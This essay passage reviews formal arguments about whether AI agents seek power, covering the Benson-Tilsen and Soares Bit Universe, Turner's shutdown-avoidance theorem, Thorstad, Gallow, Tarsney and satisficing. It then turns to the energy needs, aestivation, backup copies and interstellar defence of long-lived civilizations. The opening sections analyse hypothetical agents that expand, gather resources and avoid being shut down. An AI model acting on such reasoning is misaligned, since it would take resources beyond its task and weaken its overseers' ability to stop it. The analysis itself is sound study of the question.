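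Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave uncertainty out of their model, but it is easy to add. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that one of the bits in A is really a 0, and that finding and correcting it would take one unit of energy. The expected number of 1s is now a millionth short of three. Burning a bit in B would close that gap, so every best plan burns one. With this small doubt, an agent that otherwise had no reason to expand will do so whenever expanding requires no sacrifice.

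A common argument holds that powerful machines would leave people alone because space has so much more to offer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute a version of it to Tipler and reply that an agent could take the resources of both space and Earth. A square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, which is worth collecting if the agent has a use for it. Their reply is strong for an agent with unbounded values. An agent with satiable values might have no use for the sunlight, but only if its remaining doubts are too small, or too hard to resolve, to justify collecting it.

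### What the theorems leave out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that these results are neither new nor surprising. An agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly, just as Thorstad, who cares little for coffee beans, grinds them every morning. But he argues that the theorems give no reason to expect agents to be so indifferent. The designers of the agent in the Bit Universe could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources into that region rather than take them out.

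Thorstad also lists ways to make an agent less willing to strip one region for the sake of another, including risk aversion and bounded values. As the paperclip AI example shows, a bound isn't enough by itself, but combining it with even a weak preference for leaving things alone can be very effective. If the AI is already 99.9999% sure of success, more resources can add at most a millionth to its expected value. If it also assigns a value of more than two millionths to leaving a galaxy untouched, it will do so.

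In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, that agents will therefore pursue some power, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Agents with several goals don't sacrifice all the others to advance one.

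That is a good reason to doubt that a capable AI would ruin the Earth to count paperclips. It is a weaker reason to think that a civilization would ignore distant galaxies, since it wouldn't be taking them from anyone. Having several aims doesn't necessarily restrain expansion either. A society that wants a fixed number of homes, a library and a garden may still seek more resources because it can doubt whether it has secured each of them. Another aim restrains expansion only if expansion would interfere with it, as it would with the aim of keeping wild places wild.

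Thorstad also criticizes a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They considered all the ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among the states it could reach, and proved that in most of them the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Being shut down closes off every option, so most such agents would avoid it. In reply, Thorstad imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting implies that most agents would go there and spend their time on something like counting sheep. If we think a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, we should be equally suspicious of the original count. The example also shows that having more options need not require more space, since a computer on one planet could offer an agent more distinct states than it could ever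 visit.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the idea more broadly by asking what a superintelligent agent called Sia would probably do if her desires were chosen at random. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one of his examples, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. She also tends to keep her present desires and to prefer acts that give her more choices later. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rational agents must preserve their goals.

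Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. His finding is an average over every possible desire, including the desire to own as little as possible, so we can't use it to predict what an agent with one particular goal would do. The paperclip AI has a definite goal, and whether it expands depends on how much expansion would require and how risky it would be.

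### Agents that are easy to please

A more recent formal analysis, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), comes closer to the case of satiable values. Tarsney represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events, in which the agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

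Most real choices give an agent more of one kind of power and less of another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

An agent that is easy to please thinks nine of the outcomes are perfect and one is worthless. It gets an expected value of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that is hard to please thinks one outcome is perfect and nine are worthless. It gets 1/9 from the first position and 1/4 from the second, so it chooses the second. Tarsney uses such cases to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose unless we know something about their goals.

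For civilizations with satiable values, almost any future in which they keep a few solar systems is usually about as good as it could be. They will mostly want the power to prevent a few disasters. They may have to travel far from home to prevent those that could start there, but this gives them no reason to fill every galaxy they can reach.

Tarsney also considers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. He expects it to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it would require a large sacrifice. To illustrate the first exception, suppose a successful attempt is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.999999 would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of failure, while an agent whose prospects are worth 0.000001 would accept a risk of up to 99.9999%. Near-absolute power would still attract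 the first agent if seeking it carried no risk and required no sacrifice. The paperclip AI keeps checking under the same condition.

### Accepting what is good enough

The agents so far all look for the best plan. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon suggested that an agent could instead satisfice, accepting any plan that is good enough. The paperclip AI was still maximizing when it stopped after two expansions, because it stopped when further checks weren't worth the risk. If it had been willing to accept a 99.99% chance of success, it would have stopped before the first expansion.

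Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives a similar example of an agent that values each paperclip equally and accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine. Once it is 90% sure it has made ten, it can stop making paperclips and stop counting the ones it has.

A threshold rules out bad plans but not extreme ones. Taking over the galaxy to guarantee ten paperclips would also meet the threshold. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a gamble with a 10^-100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips would meet it too, because the expected total is ten, although the gamble will almost certainly produce none. Counting no more than nine paperclips in any outcome would rule out the gamble. But if the agent then maximized this capped total, it would return to endless checking, and if it accepted anything close to nine, taking over the galaxy would be acceptable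 again.

Armstrong's main worry is that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. Another commenter described a game show in which a contestant wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5. She can raise it to nine only by first making herself a maximizer, who would hold out for ten. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that building a powerful agent to do the work is a sure way to satisfice, and that agent might not stop when the target is met.

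These cases show only what a satisficer could do, because the definition doesn't determine which plan it chooses when several pass the threshold. An agent that considers simple plans first and takes the first acceptable one will probably stay near home, whereas one that picks at random from all acceptable plans might do almost anything. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a related agent that aims to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. It would have no reason to exceed the target on average, but if the target were one million paperclips, this rule alone would also allow a coin toss between none and two million. Satisficing removes the pressure to expand, but it doesn't make restraint likely on its own.

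### Deadlines and repeated goals

A time limit can remove the motive to keep checking. Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind first would only keep you waiting. But once it has delivered the milk, it is no longer in a hurry, and if it can doubt that it made the delivery, it is in the same position as the paperclip AI.

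A goal of delivering the milk within the next ten minutes is safer, because nothing the agent does afterwards can change whether it succeeded. The deadline also limits how far away useful resources can be. In ten minutes, a signal can travel five light minutes and back, which isn't far enough to reach the Sun. With a deadline of a century, nothing more than 50 light years away could help unless it was already sending something to the agent. The agent might still take a great deal from nearby before time ran out, so a deadline limits how far away it can get resources more reliably than how much it takes.

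Even a deadline doesn't fully remove the problem of doubt. An agent that can't rule out having imagined a million paperclips also can't rule out having misread the clock, so there is always some chance that it still has time to act and that more checking would help. But checking helps only if both the clock and the count are wrong. If those errors are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance, further checking could gain at most one part in a trillion, so a much smaller downside is enough to stop it than if only the count were in doubt.

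Many goals have to be met repeatedly. An AI that must make a million paperclips every year could endanger future batches by checking this year's too thoroughly. Turning the Earth into counting equipment, for example, might cause an accident or provoke people to resist. After thousands of recounts, such dangers are almost certainly greater than the chance that the last count was wrong. A civilization that wants its members to live comfortably every year faces much the same risk, since a reckless attempt to secure this century could ruin all the later ones. But it also needs energy for each of those years.

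## The energy needs of a civilization that wants to last indefinitely

A civilization that wants to last as long as possible can need a vast amount of energy in total even if it needs very little in any one year. If it uses energy at a steady rate P and has a store E, the store lasts for a time E/P, so doubling the store doubles the lifespan. If its members want only modest comfort each year but value each additional year as much as the one before, their wants are satiable within a year, but their values over the whole future are linear in energy.

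The table shows how long different energy stores would last if a civilization used 12 trillion watts, the power humanity controls now. The last three rows assume the civilization can turn all of a star's mass into energy. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) puts the average star at 0.7 times the mass of the Sun.

| Store | Years at humanity's present consumption |
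|---|---|
| The Sun's remaining light, all captured and saved | 2 × 10^23 |
| The Sun's whole mass | 5 × 10^26 |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | 8 × 10^37 |
| All the stars in the reachable universe | 7 × 10^47 |

A civilization would need only a finite amount of energy if its existence had a fixed end date. Protons may eventually decay, which would destroy all atoms, though Sandberg and his co-authors say this would take at least 10^34 years. Lasting until then at present consumption would use up the mass of about 20 million Suns, or roughly a ten-thousandth of the Milky Way's stars. If matter is stable for much longer, even the reachable universe might not be enough.

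A civilization could also live on much less energy than we do. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that if people became software, all of humanity could run on solar panels covering part of the Sahara. He thought this future might not be stable, because someone would eventually want to explore space. Using less energy makes any store of it last longer, but at any given rate of use, doubling the store still doubles how long it lasts.

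### The cost of erasing a bit

Physics limits how far a thinking civilization can reduce its consumption. A computer can in principle calculate without using up energy if it can run every step backwards. It saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then reverses its steps until its memory is blank again.

Erasing a bit is different, because a 0 and a 1 both end up as 0 and nothing in the memory shows which it was. The lost information has to leave as heat, and the minimum energy this takes is

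E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature, measured from absolute zero, of whatever absorbs the heat. This is called Landauer's limit. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. It is a hundred times lower if the heat goes into the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which now fills space at about 3 kelvin.

A mind that runs for long enough must erase information. Its memory is finite, so it must clear space for anything new, and it must also correct errors from heat and quantum effects.

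Erasing a bit takes less energy as the universe expands and the background radiation cools. But if the expansion keeps accelerating, the horizon beyond which nothing can reach us gives off faint radiation at 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the background will cool to this temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. Refrigerating a computer below that would use more energy than it saved. Each erasure will therefore take at least 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, and any finite store of energy will run out. The Sun's mass, converted entirely to energy, would be enough for about 7 × 10^99 erasures.

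### Dyson's plan for living forever

In 1979, before astronomers knew the expansion of the universe was accelerating, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could go on forever with a finite amount of energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on the material it is made of. A copy of a mind running at half the temperature would then have the same experiences at half the speed. It would use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half the energy.

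Waste heat limits how cold a mind can run. The power a mind needs falls as the square of its temperature, but the power it can radiate falls as the cube, so below some temperature it produces heat faster than it can radiate it. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the mind would be active only part of the time while its radiator worked continuously.

If a mind's temperature and the share of time it is awake both fall as t^(-3/8), where t is the age of the universe, its rate of experience falls as t^(-3/4). Its total experience then grows without limit as t^(1/4), increasing tenfold each time the universe becomes 10,000 times older. Average power falls as t^(-9/8), which is just fast enough to keep the total energy used finite. By Dyson's estimate, a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on the energy the Sun gives off in a few hours. If he was right, even a civilization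 that wanted to live forever would not need a second star.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), argued that he was wrong. If the expansion keeps accelerating, the minimum temperature prevents energy use from falling far enough, so endless experience would take endless energy. They also gave reasons why the plan would fail in any universe that expands forever:

- A hibernating society needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and one built from a finite number of particles will eventually break while everyone is asleep.
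- The society would receive only a finite number of particles of background light over all time, so it would eventually lose thermal contact with its surroundings.
- A finite memory has to erase. A society could avoid this by reshuffling the same data forever, but Krauss and Starkman didn't think this would count as life.

They also calculated that no civilization can collect an infinite amount of energy, even in an infinite universe, because matter thins out faster than machines can gather it.

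According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his argument still works for analog computers, unless the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. An analog memory stores information in a smoothly varying quantity, such as the angle between two stars, which Dyson said observers could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* stresses that the outcome depends on what dark energy is, which nobody knows. On present evidence, a civilization should plan on a finite number of thoughts, but Krauss and Starkman accept that beings with metabolisms like ours could in principle last for more than 10^50 years.

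### Starlight that nobody uses

Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star like the Sun radiates away only 0.068% of its mass over its whole life, even though the Sun turns about four million tonnes of its mass into light every second. If energy is finite, letting the stars shine into empty space therefore wastes less of it than it might seem.

How much this matters depends on a civilization's technology. If it can convert any kind of matter into energy, it could let the Sun burn out and still have more than 99.9% of the original energy. One method Sandberg described to 80,000 Hours is to feed matter into the disc around a black hole, where it gives off energy as it falls in. This would release only part of the matter's energy, but far more than fusion can.

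Fusing hydrogen into helium converts only 0.7% of its mass into energy. If a civilization has no better energy source than fusion, stars are burning its only useful fuel. Hydrogen makes up about three quarters of ordinary matter today, but Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that its share will approach 20% over about a trillion years. A civilization that depends on fusion would therefore have good reason to reach other stars early, to capture their light or stop them from burning. One that could convert any matter into energy would lose little by leaving the stars alone for billions of years.

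A civilization that could neither store energy nor convert mass into energy should look for a dim star. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) gives formulas for the lifetime and brightness of stars of different masses. By these formulas, a star with a fifth of the Sun's mass lasts about 560 billion years, or 56 times the Sun's total lifetime. It has 0.6% of the Sun's brightness, which is nearly 200 billion times the power humanity controls. By moving to such a star, a civilization with modest needs could last about a hundred times longer than the Sun's remaining life.

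### Bringing stars home

Hooper was mainly concerned with a civilization that wants as much usable energy as possible. He proposed that it spread outward before cosmic expansion carries the other galaxies out of reach, surround the stars it reaches with structures that capture all their light, and use that energy to push the stars back toward home. Once the stars were close enough, gravity would hold them there.

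Reflecting a star's light in one direction would accelerate the star much too slowly. After a billion years, a star like the Sun would be moving at only 0.007% of the speed of light. It could reach 1.2% if all the captured energy went into its motion, with some of its mass thrown out as propellant. Hooper does not specify how a civilization would do this.

Heavy stars would burn out before they arrived, and very light ones would produce too little power to outrun the expansion. The best candidates have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. At speeds of up to a tenth of the speed of light, the civilization could collect them from as far as about 160 million light years away. This is a hundredth of the distance to the edge of the reachable universe, so the region would contain about a millionth of the reachable volume. But Hooper estimates that in 30 billion years the civilization would have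 several thousand times as much starlight as it would have had without collecting stars.

Hooper wrote in Scientific American that every act requires energy, so harnessing as many stars as possible would help a civilization whatever its goal. That isn't true of a civilization that already has enough energy for everything it will ever do. But one that wanted to sustain a single home for as long as possible could make it last thousands of times longer by harnessing more stars.

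A total utilitarian would have less reason to bring stars home and would do better to use their matter where it is. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization that gathered matter from as far away as possible would get only 7.7% of the reachable mass home, because moving the matter would use up the rest. Gathering makes sense mainly for a civilization that wants to stay in one place, or whose members value being in contact with each other.

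### Waiting for a colder universe

Since erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe, a civilization might do better to save its energy until the universe cools. Staying dormant until then is called aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. Sandberg and colleagues proposed it as an answer to the Fermi paradox. Their hypothesis, which makes six assumptions, is that we see no aliens because most of them are dormant.

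1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes of space and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some mature civilizations aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

Sandberg and colleagues consider the first two likely, and point out that if either is false, that would explain why we see nobody. They find the third and fourth hard to judge. The third matters because a group that woke early could use up the resources everyone else was saving. It would hold for a singleton, a civilization with a single highest level of decision-making that can settle its internal conflicts.

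The argument for the fifth assumption is that waiting lets a civilization do far more with the same energy. The background temperature is now about 3 kelvin and will fall to 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, when a joule will be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures. Even an impatient civilization might agree to wait, since it wouldn't experience the delay.

But computing heats a civilization, so it would get the full gain only by computing extremely slowly. The table shows how many bits it could erase at different working temperatures using the energy in the ordinary matter of a supercluster. Each figure is that energy divided by kT ln 2.

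| Working temperature | Pace | Erasures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kelvin | Today, as fast as it likes | 10^85 |
| 8 × 10^-6 kelvin | Everything used within 10^33 years | 10^90 |
| 10^-8 kelvin | Everything used within 6 × 10^44 years | 10^93 |
| 3 × 10^-30 kelvin | 100 quadrillion years for each erasure | 10^115 |

Sandberg and colleagues report 10^80 for the second case, but their own figures for power and temperature give about 10^90. The third case, which they consider more realistic than the last, gives a gain of about 300 million, but only if matter survives far beyond 10^34 years.

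### What waiting does for those who stay home

Sandberg and colleagues point out that at the full multiplier of 10^30, the mass of the Earth, if used late, would power more computation than burning the entire observable universe today. The Earth has about 10^-28 of the universe's mass, so the advantage is a factor of about a hundred. At 10^-8 kelvin, the Earth's mass would match only about 900 Suns burned today, but that is still a lot for a civilization that never left its own planet.

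Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilizations with bounded values might therefore be common, staying at home until the universe is cold enough to satisfy them. They add that waiting is risky if there are expansive neighbours. Even if many civilizations waited, that wouldn't explain the Fermi paradox, since others could still be expanding where we could see them.

Waiting for the universe to cool helps most when a civilization wants a fixed total amount of thought or experience, because waiting reduces the matter it needs. A civilization that wants as much as possible also gains from waiting, but twice the matter still gives it twice as much thought or experience. People with bodies like ours would gain almost nothing, because they have to stay warm however cold the sky is.

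### Looking for sleepers

The hypothesis is testable because a sleeping civilization would want to protect the matter it is keeping for later. Sandberg and colleagues predict that something should be suppressing the processes that waste matter. Galaxies might lose less gas and fewer stars to intergalactic space than expected, or gravity might hold together larger groups of galaxies than standard cosmology predicts.

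If sleepers can convert mass into energy, the loss of starlight would be too small to justify visible action. Collisions between galaxies are more serious, because they throw out dark matter that might be usable as fuel. Moving a galaxy out of the way over a billion years would give off as much light as 5 × 10^14 Suns, which we would notice. We see nothing like this, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers nearby either don't want much extra matter or don't mind if it drifts apart. Sleepers with satiable values would fit this description, but we would also see nothing if there were no sleepers.

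### The objection to waiting

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no need to wait for the sky to cool, because erasing a bit uses up negentropy and doesn't require dumping heat into the sky. Negentropy is how much more disordered a system could be than it is. One bit of it erases one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of the sky.

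Suppose a civilization has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running between them can power the erasures that computing requires and push the resulting disorder into the cold rock. This can continue until the rocks are at the same temperature, without releasing any heat into space. After all that computing, the civilization can still use the colder sky later. The universe is full of such temperature differences today, so aliens have no reason to sleep through this era.

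Waiting helps only after a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. The temperature difference between its uniformly warm matter and the cooling sky is then all it has left to use. Suppose the sky cools to half the temperature of that matter. If the civilization uses the temperature difference once, at the end, it gets 0.31 units of erasures, where the size of the unit depends on how much heat the matter holds. If it uses the difference in ten equal steps as the sky cools, it gets only 0.025 units, because the matter cools along with the sky and the difference stays small.

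Even at that stage, Bennett and colleagues see a way to avoid waiting. The civilization could trap some of the background radiation in a large insulated box and use the box as a new cold rock. It could repeat this for as long as it could find matter to build boxes from. The cooling sky is therefore an extra reason to seize as much of the universe as possible, including matter that has no other use.

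Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarized the argument fairly. A defender could reply that no insulation is perfect, so some heat from early computing would leak away while the sky was still warm. Bennett and colleagues list the limits of insulation and the finite size of atoms among the problems they leave out. They also say that both sides' conclusions may fail if the radiation within reach can absorb only a finite amount of heat. In the forum thread *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy*, one person deferred to Bennett's expertise in thermodynamics. Another saw a separate reason not to wait, since an AI might need its results early enough to influence the fate of the universe.

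The objection seems right about the present era, and it weakens the comparison between the Earth and the universe. Whoever controlled the universe could compute now without giving up the later gain, so the Earth wouldn't have the advantage. But Bennett and colleagues agree that, in their simple model, used-up matter can support more erasures as the sky gets colder, so a civilization that stayed at home might still do an enormous amount of computing with one planet.

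### How many copies survival takes

An accident could still destroy a civilization with plenty of energy. In the same interview, Sandberg said that civilizations don't seem to become more likely to collapse as they age. If so, they mostly fail through bad luck, and the best protection is backup civilizations that can resettle the ruins.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how many backups a civilization would need to survive indefinitely. Suppose each copy independently has a probability μ of being destroyed in a given period, and the survivors quickly replace any that are lost. With N copies, the chance of losing them all in one period is μ^N. If N stays fixed, all the copies will eventually be lost in the same period. But if N grows fast enough, the sum of these chances over all periods is finite, which leaves a nonzero chance of surviving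 forever.

They proved that N can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. For instance, suppose each copy has a 1% chance of destruction per century. With two copies, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 per century, so they would last about a million years on average. Suppose the civilization then adds a third copy after ten centuries, a fourth after a hundred, and another whenever its age has grown tenfold. The risk of losing every copy is 0.09% over the first nine centuries, 0.009% over the next ninety, and so on, for a total of 0.1%. The civilization would have a 99.9% chance of surviving forever, and after 10^34 years it would have only 34 copies.

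At one copy per solar system, those copies would occupy a tiny territory. The civilization might need fewer if it kept getting safer. For example, if the risk to a single copy fell with the inverse square of time, the total risk would be finite and the civilization would need no backups.

The weak point is the assumption that the copies fail independently. Copies around one unstable star could all die together, and a large collection might attract attackers. If 90% of the copies always shared the same fate, the civilization would need about 330 copies instead of 34. If it had to square the original number, it would need about 1,200, still a tiny part of a galaxy. But if some danger threatened every copy at once and never diminished, no number of copies would be enough. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared dangers to dominate in practice, and the last of them may be the decay of matter.

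The expansion of the universe also limits where backups are useful. Copies can replace each other only while they can still reach each other, so in the very long run a civilization would have to keep them within its own group of galaxies. A copy farther away might survive a disaster at home, but it couldn't return to repair the damage.

The civilization would need far more territory for energy than for its copies. If all 34 copies were as large as present-day humanity and always awake, lasting 10^34 years would require using the mass of about 700 million Suns for energy, or less than 1% of the Milky Way's stars. Lasting 10^44 years would require only ten more copies, but also the energy of tens of millions of galaxies.

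## Claiming space for defence and to forestall rivals

Backup copies protect a civilization against accidents, but a hostile neighbour could hunt down every copy. So a civilization that wants nothing from other galaxies may still care who controls them. It might claim space to create a buffer around its home, to deny resources to future rivals, or to stop dangerous civilizations from arising.

A buffer gives warning of an attack. Suppose an attack travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, and a sentry D light years from home reports it by radio as it passes. The report reaches home D(1/v − 1) years before the attack. A sentry 100 light years out therefore gives 25 years' notice of an attack at 80% of the speed of light, but only about one year at 99%. A few machines can keep watch, but preventing an enemy from building a base nearby requires occupying the surrounding systems or removing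 their material. At the density Sandberg uses, 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year, a sphere with a radius of 100 light years contains about 17,000 systems.

To deny resources to rivals, a civilization must reach the resources first, but it doesn't have to live there or use them. The unobtrusive guards that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would be enough if they could build weapons from local material when a rival appeared. A civilization that has no use for a distant galaxy could also make it useless to everyone else without losing anything it values.

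A civilization might need only a few monitors and one rule to stop dangerous ones from arising. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that autonomous machines could enforce a ban on young civilizations launching self-replicating probes for large-scale colonization, but otherwise let them do as they liked around their own stars. According to IFLScience's *The Berserker Hypothesis*, the astronomer Carl Sagan thought any prudent civilization would prevent the construction of such probes. But a civilization would probably need self-replicating probes of its own to put monitors everywhere, so it would have to exempt itself from the ban.

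Killing off young civilizations would be a more brutal way to prevent rivals. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) uses game theory to analyse this "deadly probes" scenario. Launching such probes does not protect a civilization from probes that another has already launched, so a civilization that fears being second has a reason to launch early. However, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, we would not exist if an older civilization had prevented all others from emerging here. This is some evidence against such probes nearby, though we could only have found ourselves in a place they had missed.

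### When claiming space pays

A simple model shows what the decision depends on. Let a civilization's home be worth 1, and let q be the probability that a rival will eventually destroy it if the civilization stays put. Claiming space removes a share s of that risk but uses resources worth a fraction c of the home's value. The new colonies may also turn hostile and destroy the home themselves, with probability r.

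Staying put is worth 1 − q. Expanding is worth about 1 − q(1 − s) − c − r, so it pays when

qs > c + r.

Suppose q is 10^-4, s is 0.5 and c is 10^-6. Claiming space then removes a risk of 50 in a million and reduces the home's value by one millionth. The table shows how the answer changes with r.

| Probability that colonies turn hostile (r) | Net gain from expanding, in millionths of the home's value |
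|---|---|
| 0 | 49 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 39 |
| 1 in 20,000 | −1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −51 |

If its colonies are perfectly loyal, a civilization should expand even if it would gain nothing else from more territory. If the colonies are as likely to destroy their home civilization as the original rival was, it should not expand, because expanding removes only half of the old danger and adds a new one as large as the original.

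The value of c hardly matters here. Reducing it from one millionth to zero would raise the highest acceptable r only from 49 to 50 in a million. One millionth is about seven million times the share of the Sun's remaining energy needed to launch all of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-braked probes.

The number of colonies matters much more. If each of n colonies independently has a small probability p of turning hostile, r is about n × p. For the 17,000 systems in the buffer, p would have to be below about 3 in a billion. For a hundred sentries that removed the same share of the risk, p could be as high as one in two million. So a civilization that cares only about its home has a much stronger case for posting a few machines than for founding thousands of independent societies. A linear agent would accept a higher risk, because it would also value the colonies for what they contain.

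### Attack and defence over interstellar distances

How well territory protects its holder depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Sandberg and colleagues argue that defenders may well win because they can stockpile far more at home than an attacker can send. For example, an invader using Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-braked probes would have to launch half a million times the mass it delivered, while the defenders could use everything already in their solar system.

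Distance protects a civilization better against conquest than against destruction. An attacker that only wants to destroy things doesn't need to slow down on arrival, and at 80% of the speed of light, each kilogram hits with the energy of about 14 million tons of TNT. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* described starships travelling near light speed as perfect weapons. Dust scattered in their path might break them up, but only if the defenders saw them coming.

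Attackers from a large civilization also have an advantage that grows with time. As the call to attack spreads through their territory, it reaches larger and larger shells of settlements, so the forces arriving at the target grow with the square of time. Sandberg and colleagues combine this with Lanchester's square law, a model of warfare in which each side's losses are proportional to the size of the opposing force.

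Suppose the defenders hold a sphere of radius L and their forces are proportional to its volume. They destroy attackers at a rate αL^3, where α measures their firepower, and new attackers arrive at a rate ηt^2, where η measures how efficiently the attacker can transport its forces. The attack starts to gain ground when arrivals exceed losses, at time

t = √(αL^3/η).

By then the attacker has sent forces proportional to t^3, and therefore to L^4.5. Doubling the defenders' radius makes their territory eight times as valuable, but conquering it takes about 23 times as much force. That would give a civilization with modest wants a reason to grow, since the smallest territories would give a conqueror the most value for the force used.

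Sandberg and colleagues say the time grows with L^(2/3), not L^(3/2), which makes the cost grow only as L^2. Small civilizations would then offer the least gain relative to cost, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest that overlooking them may be rational. Their exponents for α and η match the calculation above, so the 2/3 looks like an inverted 3/2. But the model assumes that the defenders can use all their forces at once, which they couldn't do across thousands of light years, so it is weak evidence for either conclusion.

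Defenders who are losing can still destroy what the invader came for. If an invader spends one galaxy's worth of resources to take ten galaxies, and the defenders first waste 95% of the resources in those ten, the invader ends up with half of what it spent. Sandberg thinks this scorched-earth threat is credible enough to treat claimed resources as inviolable. It would be especially credible from a civilization with satiable values, which would hardly miss the outlying galaxies it destroyed.

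The threat fails against an enemy that wants something other than resources. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilization that wants to reduce suffering meeting one that plans to maintain a great deal of it. The first would be glad to see the second's resources destroyed, even if it had to give up resources of its own.

Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, doubts that interstellar war would make sense, except perhaps between civilizations with very unequal technology. Defenders would have an enormous advantage in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces, and a would-be plunderer could always go somewhere undefended. Even if settlers had taken 99% of the Milky Way's stars, some 2.5 billion would still be free. He adds that fanatics who wanted to spread their beliefs would do better to transmit them than to send an army. A ring of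 fortified systems would do little to stop such transmissions.

The argument about undefended stars holds only while some remain. A rival with linear values would take those first, but it would still want the defended stars once the others ran out. A civilization with modest wants might therefore be safe for a very long time and then find itself surrounded.

According to Sandberg and colleagues, two mature civilizations that met while expanding would be almost evenly matched, because each would be spreading as fast as physics allows and could draw only on the settlements that news of the meeting had reached. They could fight, agree on a border, or join together if their aims were compatible. If both were saving resources for a colder universe, fighting would make sense only if it prevented larger losses later.

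The expansion of space will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from each other, after which no invader could cross between them. A civilization in the Milky Way would need permanent defences only against others in the Local Group. If it had claimed more distant galaxies purely for protection, it could let them go once they were too far away to be a threat.

### The advantage of arriving first

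A civilization that expands early can have defences in place when latecomers arrive. It may also settle regions that later civilizations can never reach. So a civilization that only wants to keep rivals out has the same reason to arrive first as one that wants the resources for itself.

Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins everything, because it can send a faster probe to every target the poorer group chooses. Concentrating on a few targets doesn't help the poorer group, because the richer group can concentrate on them too. Secrecy gives the poorer group a better chance. Once both groups have reached the highest practical speed, extra wealth buys more probes but not an earlier arrival.

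Launching first isn't always best. In one of Sandberg's examples, a rich group sends a ship at 83% of the speed of light to a destination 200 light years away, and it arrives after 240 years. A poorer group can reach only 55% and would take 361 years. But if it spends 7 to 40 years gathering material nearby, it can launch a faster ship and overtake the rich group's, arriving after as little as 214 years. The rich group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby material before launching its long-range ship.

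Better technology can also make up for a late start. If we ignore the expansion of space, a ship travelling a billion light years at 81% of the speed of light could leave 15 million years after one travelling at 80% and still arrive first. A civilization that isn't sure whether it needs to expand therefore has time to look for rivals and improve its probes. Waiting is riskier if a competitor with equally good technology is already on the way.

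The best place to send probes depends on how common other civilizations are. The nearest galaxies are few and unlikely to have been claimed, while the farthest will probably have been claimed by the time the probes arrive. Sandberg calculates that a civilization trying to claim space before others should concentrate on the distance at which it expects to meet its neighbours. If that distance is beyond the reachable universe, it doesn't need to worry about aliens getting there first. A civilization with satiable values would then have little to fear except rivals from its own home.

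### Colonies as threats

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his book *Dark Skies* that settling space would create dangers of this kind. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* lists six threats from the book, including "malefic geopolitics", which includes the tendency of different environments in space to create cultural differences among settlers. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* reports that Deudney would forgo settlement altogether, or at least for several centuries.

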